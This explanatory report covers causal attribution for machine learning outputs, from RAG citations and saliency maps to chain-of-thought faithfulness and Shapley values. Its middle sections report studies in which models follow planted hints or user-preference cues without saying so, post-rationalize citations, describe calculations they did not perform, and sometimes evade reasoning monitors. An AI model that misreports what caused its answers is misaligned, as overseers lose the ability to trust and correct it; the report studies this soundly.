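# Finding what caused a machine learning model's output, and why a plausible explanation is not enough

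## What does it mean for something to have caused a model's output?

Attribution, in machine learning, is the task of identifying what was responsible for a model's output. A developer needs it to find out why a chatbot keeps repeating a falsehood, and a novelist might need it to show that her books shaped the text a company now sells. Both want to know the cause, but they usually get an explanation, which can be clear, relevant and even true about the world and still describe something that made no difference to the output.

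Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for the capital of Germany. The chatbot combines a large language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with a search system that fetches a few documents and adds them to the model's input along with the question. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The chatbot answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and links to one of the documents. What caused the model to write "Berlin"?

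An input feature, a document in the context, a training example or an internal component can each count as a source of the answer. An input feature is part of the prompt, such as the word "Germany", and replacing it with "France" would presumably change the answer. The documents in the context are the ones fetched for the model, some of which may state the fact while others are no use. Training examples make up the text from which an automatic procedure set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The internal components are the parts of the model that produced this particular answer, such as single neurons, whole layers, or attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

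Separate research communities, each with its own vocabulary, developed around input features, training data and internal components. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that they mostly share the same techniques: disturb a part and watch the output, calculate how steeply the output responds to a tiny change, or fit a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour. Fetched documents are also input features, since the model receives them in the same stream of text as the question, but this report treats them separately because a reader can open and check them.

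The four questions can have different answers that are all correct. The word "Germany", a sentence in an encyclopedia that the model trained on, and a particular attention head may all have been necessary for the output. The encyclopedia sentence could affect the output only through weights that components like that head use. Identifying one cause therefore doesn't make the others less responsible, and a good answer to one question still leaves the others open.

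### Rerunning the model with one part changed

An intervention, which means deliberately changing one part of a system and letting the rest respond, would help answer any of these questions. Observation alone gives weaker evidence. Suppose researchers notice that a pattern of activity in the middle of a model predicts whether it will refuse a request. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how little such a finding establishes, since something earlier in the model could be producing both the pattern and the refusal. If the researchers set the pattern directly and the refusals change, then the pattern does affect refusal, at least on the prompts they tried. This still doesn't show that the pattern is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that it would behave the same way on a new kind of prompt.

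A counterfactual question is narrower because it concerns a single occasion. Given this prompt and the answer the model gave, what would it have written if the document had been missing? Joshi and colleagues place these questions on a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with association at the bottom, intervention in the middle and counterfactuals at the top. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next one up.

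In language models, an intervention and a counterfactual differ partly because of chance. A chatbot normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so a second run without the document may differ from the first by chance alone. Averaging over many runs shows researchers what removing the document does in general. To learn how it would have changed the one answer the chatbot actually gave, they have to keep the random draws the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) works back from the observed sentence to random draws that could have produced it, then uses the same draws in the altered run. A simpler method is to always take the most probable token, as Khan and Bhuyan did in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), so that a rerun with nothing changed reproduces the original answer.

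In an artificial neural network, researchers can observe every unit and every connection at once and run exactly the experiment they want, as *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) also describes such networks as fully observable and "fully malleable". Few other objects of science allow this. A historian cannot rerun 1914 without the assassination, and a neuroscientist can record only some of the activity in a living brain and often cannot run the experiment that would best test a hypothesis about it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) formalizes the idea of intervening on a network by treating its graph of computations as its causal graph. Intervening on a component means replacing the function it computes with a constant, regardless of its inputs, while everything downstream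 computes as usual.

The experiments can be simple. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) asked a model each question twice using the same prompt, once with a document that contained the answer and once with a distractor that had a matching sentence structure. Any difference between the two runs had to come from the change of document.

Internal components are harder to test. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) illustrates one method, causal tracing, with the prompt "The capital of Canada is". Researchers add noise to the numbers that represent the subject until the model no longer produces "Ottawa". Then they copy back part of the internal state from a run without noise, at one layer and one position in the text, and see whether "Ottawa" returns. If it does, that state was enough to recover the fact under those conditions. Removing a part tests whether the model needed it, and a part can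 pass either test while failing the other.

Even full access to a model has limits. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* concludes that recording technology was not the only bottleneck and that the tools of analysis may also be inadequate. The influence of training data is also hard to test. Removing a document from the context takes one more run of the model, but removing a training example requires retraining the model without it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, judged that retraining a large language model from scratch takes too many resources to be practical. Repeating fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on less data, is more feasible.

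### Support, contribution and persuasion

Even someone who could run every experiment would still have to decide what "attribution" means. Worledge and colleagues noticed that two fields used the word differently, and named each use. *Corroborative* attribution means finding sources that support what the output says, and *contributive* attribution means finding sources that helped produce it.

Corroboration is a relation between two pieces of text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing for it by asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. In the paper's example, the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out passes against a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth and the date of the album,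 but not his age. The test does not refer to the system that wrote the statement. Worledge and colleagues observe that the same sources would still corroborate the statement if a different model had produced it.

Whether a source contributed to an output depends on the model. Worledge and colleagues define a training source's importance by how the result would differ if the model had been trained on everything except that source. They apply the term "contribution" only to training data. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extends it to documents in the context, where the test is far easier to run. If a passage led the model to make a statement, removing the passage should substantially affect the response.

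Corroboration and contribution can each occur without the other. Suppose a model misreads a passage and writes something false. A search for corroboration finds nothing, because no document supports the statement, but a search for contribution should find the misread passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that someone trying to correct the statement would want to see that passage.

The opposite case is more misleading because nothing looks wrong. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* with the capital of Germany, a fact that is both stored in the model's weights and stated in a retrieved document. The model may have taken "Berlin" from the document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then cited a document that happened to agree, which they call post-rationalization. The answer and citation are the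 same either way, so a reader who follows the link can confirm the fact but can't tell which happened.

Wallat and colleagues therefore require that a cited document was in the model's context, supports the statement, and also had a causal effect on it. The causal requirement hardly matters in the Berlin example, but it matters in law or medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader who cannot easily check the answer takes the citation as a sign that the model worked from the evidence. Citations that fail this requirement are not rare. Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of a model's own answer into a passage it had not cited, and on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions the citation moved to the doctored passage for 9 to 15 per cent of claims.

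Another kind of explanation is meant to satisfy the person asking. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion among the uses of explanations, along with teaching and assigning blame, and links the appeal of convincing explanations to the stories people tell afterward to justify what they did. If the chatbot added a fluent paragraph about consulting an encyclopedia, most users would be content, but the paragraph would not be evidence that the encyclopedia had any effect on the answer.

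### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the usual terms for this difference. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that nobody has a standard account of what a model's reasoning process is. Attribution needs only a more modest definition, under which a faithful attribution matches what made the difference to the output.

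People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not establish that it is faithful either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they would trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights showed what the model had used. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a judge who is given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a list of reasons that the judge takes to be the model's own. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing that judge could receive.

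A claim that an explanation is faithful needs a test that it could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires this of any explanation, because almost any explanation would pass a test that can only come out positive. On the causal reading, the test is whether the explanation correctly predicts what would happen if someone altered the state it describes. A method that fails one such test need not be rejected. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, so that they can say a method is good enough for one task, or one region of inputs, and not for another.

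### What the word "cause" leaves open

A faithful attribution should match the *causal source set*, meaning the sources whose removal or change, alone or together, would change the output. Applying this definition requires specifying what replaces a missing source and what counts as a change in the output.

Whether a piece of training data contributed to an output depends on what counts as a different output, as an example from Worledge and colleagues shows. A model answers the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers". Suppose the same model, trained without a certain web page, would have answered "3,475,000 meters". The page contributed if any change of wording counts, but not if only a change of meaning does. If the retrained model had instead said "At least 3,000 kilometers", the page would have contributed by either standard. Most existing methods for tracing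 outputs to training data use neither standard. They measure the change in the model's loss, a numerical score of its error, which can change even when the meaning of the answer stays the same.

The choice of replacement also matters. If we delete the document about Berlin, the answer stays "Berlin", because the weights supply it. If we instead rewrite the document to name Hamburg, a model that was relying on it may well answer "Hamburg". Both interventions are reasonable, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the document caused the answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes more generally that every method for scoring input features makes assumptions, and that a score is meaningful only relative to them. It adds that most such methods compute associations, which are causal effects only under further assumptions that researchers rarely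 state. Statisticians call the quantity a method is trying to estimate its *estimand*, and many disagreements about attributions are between people with different estimands.

Even when a causal question is fully specified, several answers may fit the evidence. An answer is *identifiable* when no other answer fits the evidence equally well. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up won't distinguish them, but a magnet will. Identifiability therefore depends on more than the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that it also depends on the questions researchers ask of the model, the explanations they are willing to consider and the data they have.

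### Three obstacles to finding the sources

The search for an output's true sources can fail for three different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

An answer may not have a unique source. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) defines a source of an answer as any subset of the data that yields the same answer, so many subsets can qualify, and the whole dataset always does. Suppose two documents each state that Berlin is the capital, and either would have been enough to produce the answer. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and under the paper's definition no experiment can determine which document was *the* source. A stricter definition of cause might count only one of them, but that result would come from the choice of definition.

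Sometimes the evidence fits more than one cause. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) shows that a passage supporting the answer can get an attribution score near zero when the model's weights hold the same fact, because removing the passage doesn't change the output. A low score may therefore mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that its content was already in the weights. A better experiment can help, such as comparing the model with a version that was never trained on the fact.

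*Finding the cause takes too much computation.* To measure the effect of leaving out each training example, researchers must retrain the model once per example. Methods that consider examples in combination need even more computation because, as Zhang and colleagues note, *n* examples have 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible subsets, and 300 examples already have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Real training sets are far larger. The open model in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) was trained on 3.2 billion documents. The OLMoTrace system finds word-for-word matches between an answer and those documents in about four and a half seconds, but Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence that supports the answer. They considered influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example without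 retraining, intractable on data of that size.

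## How can a convincing explanation name the wrong cause?

Explanations of a model's output come either from a tool that analyses the model or from the model's own written reasoning. A tool may attribute to the network a pattern that was already in the input. The model may give the reasons a person would expect, even when something else produced its answer.

### Tools that explain networks that have learned nothing

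An untrained network has the same layers and connections as the trained one, but its weights are random numbers and it has learned nothing. This makes it a useful control. If a tool gives much the same explanation for both networks, the explanation can't be about anything the trained one learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that a method rates as important to a classifier's decision. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps as they went. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change even when no learned weights remained. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score changes with a small change to each pixel, did change, as they should.

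A third method, Integrated Gradients, fell in between. It adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. In the maps for a picture of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after several rounds of randomization. But someone judging by eye would have missed that the signs in the map, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the classification, lost their relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers became random.

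Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of those labels. The network learned no real relation between images and labels, so it did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. If an explanation of medical scans stayed the same when the model was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

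Saliency maps look right because they pick out edges. An edge detector, which involves no model or training, produces strikingly similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why this happens in a network with a single layer. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active, and that pattern is different at an edge than in a uniform area, whatever the weights. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's own value also carry the shapes of the image into the map. A viewer can therefore see the outline of a bird and conclude that the network used the bird, even if the outline only reflects the edges and shapes in the image.

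A method that fails a test may still be suitable for some uses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. It used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. If the images had only one object, a correct map would presumably look much like a map of edges, and the test could hardly be used to distinguish them. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map is.

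### Testing a finding against a hundred random networks

The same problem affects tools that read a network's internal activity. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis reported parts of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after this experiment, reports a similar result with the language model BERT. In a BERT with random weights, some patterns of activity correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative.

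Correcting for the number of tests removes that result. Probes are a harder case. They are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as sentiment, from a network's activity. A probe may do far better than guessing and still reveal nothing about what the network learned. The paper proposes comparing a probe's results on the trained network with its results on random networks, instead of with guessing.

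Researchers first choose a score, such as the probe's accuracy, and measure it on the trained network. Then they give the same architecture new random weights *B* times, repeating the whole analysis each time, and count the number *k* of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

A small p-value means that random networks rarely match the trained one. Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen threshold, however few random networks the researchers use. But using fewer networks raises the smallest possible p-value, which is 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 networks and 1/101 (about 0.0099) with 100.

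The paper applied the test to three well-known kinds of finding, with 100 random networks for each:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes trained on 1,000 sentences from film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. At no layer could the test distinguish the trained BERT from the random ones, although the later layers showed a rising trend.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Probes read whether each word was a noun, a verb and so on. Only the middle layers stayed above the random networks, and by much less than their lead over the simple baseline of always naming the commonest class.
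- **Places in Pythia-160m, a small open language model.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained model's final layers clearly beat the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations.

Random networks do so well because much of the information is already in their input. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In Pythia, these embeddings alone gave the probe an R² of about 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Passing them through random layers lowered this only to about 0.38. The experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them, so the comparison measured what those layers added, which was statistically clear but small.

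The other layers of BERT do contain information about parts of speech, and the paper warns against concluding otherwise. The mistake was to infer that the network worked out this information in a particular layer because a probe could read it there. A probe can be highly accurate whether or not the network worked the information out in that layer, so accuracy alone can't identify which happened. The random networks help by ruling out one of these possibilities.

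Even a finding that passes further checks may have nothing to do with the output, because a network can contain information it never uses. Only an intervention could show that the geographic information in Pythia affects its answers. Even then, the intervention may not identify the circuit responsible, because several different circuits can pass the same test.

### Planting the cause and reading the explanation

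Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that, of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, 244 also treated it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among those on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

Researchers can check a model's written reasoning against a cause they introduced. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Because only the hint differed between the two runs, they know it caused the switch, whereas they rarely know what caused an ordinary answer.

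*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the design to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), which added cues such as a pattern in where the correct answers appeared in the examples. The cues swayed the models systematically, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detailed reasoning was no sign that the model had disclosed the hint. When further training taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

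Young's own replication covered 12 models with publicly available weights, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The kind of hint mattered a good deal, as Young's results for the five hints that added text to the prompt show:

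| What the hint told the model | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models were more forthcoming about hints that suggested rule-breaking than about social pressure. That is unfortunate for anyone using the reasoning to detect flattery.

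These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment account for the difference. He also judged his own cases in two ways. The first method used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the second accepted any text that matched a list of phrases. The overall rate was 69.7 per cent with the first method and 82.6 per cent with the second, and the rate for the professor hint was 53.9 and 97.3 per cent. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but much less often said that they were relying on the professor's answer.

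People who read only a model's final answer are also less likely to see signs of the hint. A rough keyword count found such signs in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

### Cues that arrive by other routes

A chatbot that can search a user's email or notes may pick up cues that nobody typed into the conversation. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models report these cues too. One question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue revealed the user's politics. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers put the same text either in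 the user's message or in the result of a search the model appeared to have run.

To count, the reasoning had to state a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, not just mention that preference. All 15 models stated such a decision more often for summaries than for raw material, and more often for cues in the message than for cues from a tool. The gap between message and tool cues ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. In a separate check, 11 of the models each identified the preference correctly from the cue alone more than 80 per cent of the time, so inability to read the cues can't explain much of these differences.

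A low rate of disclosure does less harm if the model rarely follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues also counted how often, out of all cases with a cue, the answer followed the preference and the reasoning stated no decision to do so. On every model, this was more common when the cue was in a tool result than when it was in the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Instructing the models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models disclosed cues in the user's message less often.

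The experiment is weaker than Young's in one respect, because it measured what models report and did not prove what caused each answer. The researchers kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but an answer can still agree with a user's politics for other reasons.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) places the cue in the model's own reasoning. The experimenters inserted a thought telling the model to leave an expected name, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some of the inserted thoughts gave a mild excuse, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had adopted Einstein's name, and others declared a hatred of humans. The inserted thoughts affected the models' answers, but the models' later explanations did not mention them. A model's explanation may therefore omit the cause of an answer even when that cause is in its own reasoning.

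The obstacle in all these experiments is again identifiability, since the same explanation could accompany an answer that the hint produced or one that it didn't. The cause is known and checking for it takes little computation, so the difficulty doesn't come from computation or the lack of a unique source.

### Models describing their own calculations

A model can explain its answer by describing a process that did not take place. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

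The description is correct as arithmetic, and most people would accept it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do addition separately, by whatever means worked. If so, nothing in that process would make the model's explanation match its method.

A model's account of which evidence it used can be wrong. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models that take both text and images. In one task, the model had to name a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. The researchers first gave it only one of these and asked for its answer, whether the evidence was sufficient, and what it would answer if it had both. Then they supplied the missing input. In the median case, the models predicted that their answer would change for 9.6 per cent of films, but it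 changed for 70.1 per cent.

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers designed the test. They counted any difference in the list of genres as a change, but the figure was still 62.9 per cent when they allowed for partly overlapping lists. They also included a sentence in the prompt saying that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When they removed that sentence for two models, the median predicted change rose from 10.3 to 32.0 per cent, still far below the actual rate.

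Models given both inputs also produced inaccurate reports of which ones they had used. According to these reports, the plot summary alone determined the genres for 48.8 per cent of films, but when the researchers removed each input in turn, they found that this was true for 25.5 per cent. The reports listed both inputs as necessary for 14.3 per cent of films, compared with 38 per cent in the removal tests.

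A smaller test used 55 questions about driving scenes. Annotators had marked which cameras showed the evidence for each answer, and the researchers split the cameras into this annotated set and the rest. When a model's explanation named one set as decisive, it named the annotated set 97.3 per cent of the time. But when the researchers removed cameras and found that the answer depended on one set in particular, that was the annotated set only 86.9 per cent of the time. The models identified the relevant evidence more often than their answers depended on it. An observer who knew the right answer would find such explanations very convincing, but would learn from them what the model should have used, which was not always what it did use. In many other cases either set alone reproduced the answer, so no single set was decisive.

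### Why stated reasoning can still be useful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests do not distinguish a false explanation from an incomplete one. A few paragraphs cannot list everything that affected a computation spread across a whole network, so leaving out the hint does not make the rest untrue. If the hint is left out only because the explanation has to be selective, more attempts should sometimes produce reasoning that mentions it. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, Google's small model gemma-3-4b had a close to 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. When the hint was in data tags or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference for the small models. People normally see only one attempt, so the explanation they read may omit the hint even when further attempts would mention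 it.

Their stronger evidence concerns what the reasoning does. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the hint, but which didn't mention it, and gave it to the model along with the original question, without the hint. They then compared the probability of the hinted answer with its probability when the model had its original reasoning:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written without it)

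This effect was above zero for the professor hint in all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore carried part of the hint's influence, rather than only justifying an answer that was already fixed. In many cases the hint also had a direct effect, raising the probability of the hinted answer while the reasoning stayed the same.

A model's written reasoning can help cause its answer without naming what caused the reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this could happen. At each step the model chooses which consideration to raise next, and a hint can tilt each choice slightly toward one answer. Every step may be reasonable on its own, so a reader would find no logical error. The reader would learn which arguments led to the answer, but not why the model picked them.

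METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a model's written reasoning can be enough for many purposes even if it omits some influences on the answer. METR treats the reasoning as a scratchpad for work the model can't easily do without writing it out. A developer watching for dangerous behaviour only needs the reasoning to contain enough to reveal that behaviour, and METR's experiments suggest that it may.

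The argument is strongest when a model cannot do the task without writing something down. A hint that states the answer takes no work to follow, so a model can use it without writing anything about it. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, also used complex hints, from which a model had to work out the answer. Google's Gemini models often followed simple hints without saying so. With complex hints, they did this at close to the rate at which they chose the same answer without a hint. As with a simple hint, Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing down any steps, and an explanation it writes afterwards cannot have been part of the calculation.

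Where the scratchpad isn't needed, reading it may add little. Gema and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge whether answers had been tailored to a user's preferences. They scored it by how often it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given both the answer and the reasoning, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The reasoning contributed 0.01 to 0.02 of that when the cue was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the reasoning, and did so in both settings.

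Another way to measure the value of an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, adopted this approach partly because they expect hint tests to stop working as better models stop falling for hints. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected the answers and explanations. Five other models then predicted how each of the 18 would answer a similar question, for example about a patient of a different age, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

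gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The actual gains ran from 11 to 36.5 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. A stronger model should have been able to write merely plausible explanations just as well.

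This supports trusting explanations on average, but not trusting any particular one. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

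## If several sources would each have been enough, which one is the cause?

Changing one detail exposed what GPT-5.2's explanation had left out, but changing one thing at a time is less reliable when the output is overdetermined, meaning that several sources would each have been enough to produce it. Removing any single source then leaves the output unchanged, as with the two documents that each named Berlin as the capital.

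Suppose a chatbot can't give the year a small museum opened without looking it up, and its search system fetches two documents, A and B, that each state the year. The output counts as 1 if the chatbot gives the right year and 0 if it doesn't. Deleting either document alone leaves the output at 1, because the chatbot can still get the year from the other. Deleting both changes it to 0, so the output is A OR B.

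Now suppose neither document states the year. A says the museum opened three years after the town bridge, and B says when the bridge opened. The chatbot needs both, so the output depends on A AND B, and deleting either document changes it. When neither document is deleted, the chatbot gives the same right answer in both cases, so only an experiment can tell them apart.

### Scores that leave out the structure

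Let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the sources in the set *S* are present. The leave-one-out effect of a source is *v* with every source present, minus *v* with every source except that one. For OR, this is 1 − 1 = 0 for each document, and for AND it is 1 − 0 = 1. The scores therefore distinguish OR, (0, 0), from AND, (1, 1), but they don't distinguish OR from a case where the chatbot already knew the year and both documents were about gardening, which also gives (0, 0).

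Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with backups by imagining that the sources arrive one after another. Each source gets credit for the change it makes on arrival, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. *n* sources have this formula, as *Additive Models Explained* (2025) sets it out:

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

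The sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain source *i*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in *S* arrive before *i*.

A document's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the documents can be added. In the OR case, whichever document comes first supplies the year and the second adds nothing. In the AND case, the first adds nothing and the second completes the answer. Each document's value is 1/2 in both cases, so you can't tell from the Shapley values whether deleting A would change the answer.

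*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the OR case to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy. Two AI models with identical responses each get half the credit, although either could replace the other. Whether this is a defect depends on what the credit is for. Someone deciding which model to switch off needs to know that one of them is spare. But a person paying the publishers of A and B for the museum's opening year would be unlikely to use leave-one-out scores, under which both publishers would get nothing because either source would have been enough.

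Leave-one-out can also understate contributions without reducing all of them to zero. In one case from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the reference scores for three cooperating agents were 3, 11 and 0. The leave-one-out scores were 0, 8 and 0, so the first agent appeared to contribute nothing.

A third document makes the limits of both scores clearer. Let A and B imply the year between them, as in the AND case, and let C state it outright. The output is now (A AND B) OR C. Every leave-one-out effect is zero, because C covers for A and B, and they cover for C. The Shapley values come from the six possible orders:

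| Order of arrival | Document that completes the answer |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | C |
| C, B, A | C |

Of the six possible orders for adding the sources, A and B each complete the answer in one and C does so in four, so their scores are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Ranking C highest is reasonable, but you can't tell from the scores that A is useless without B, or that changing the answer requires deleting C and either A or B.

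Reporting leave-one-out effects and Shapley values together would distinguish OR from AND, but it doesn't work in general. With three documents, every leave-one-out effect is zero and every Shapley value is 1/3, whether any one document is enough or it takes any two. But changing the answer requires deleting all three documents in the first case and only two in the second.

A list with one number per source can't show how the sources act in combination. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) start with a lawn that both rain and a sprinkler have wetted, where changing either one alone has no effect. They therefore measure the effect of changing each *set* of variables at once, and prove that all of these measurements are needed. For any set, there are two causal models that agree about every other set but give the event different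 causal histories. A complete account thus needs a number for every combination. Lee and colleagues then summarize these numbers with a version of the Shapley value, which is practical but not a complete account.

### What counts as an actual cause

An attribution for a single output names an *actual* cause, a particular fact that brought about a particular outcome. "His smoking caused his cancer" is a claim of this kind, whereas "Smoking causes cancer" is a general causal claim. Lawyers identify actual causes with the "but-for" test, under which A caused the outcome if the outcome would not have happened without A. In the OR case, where either document alone would have been enough, neither document passes this test.

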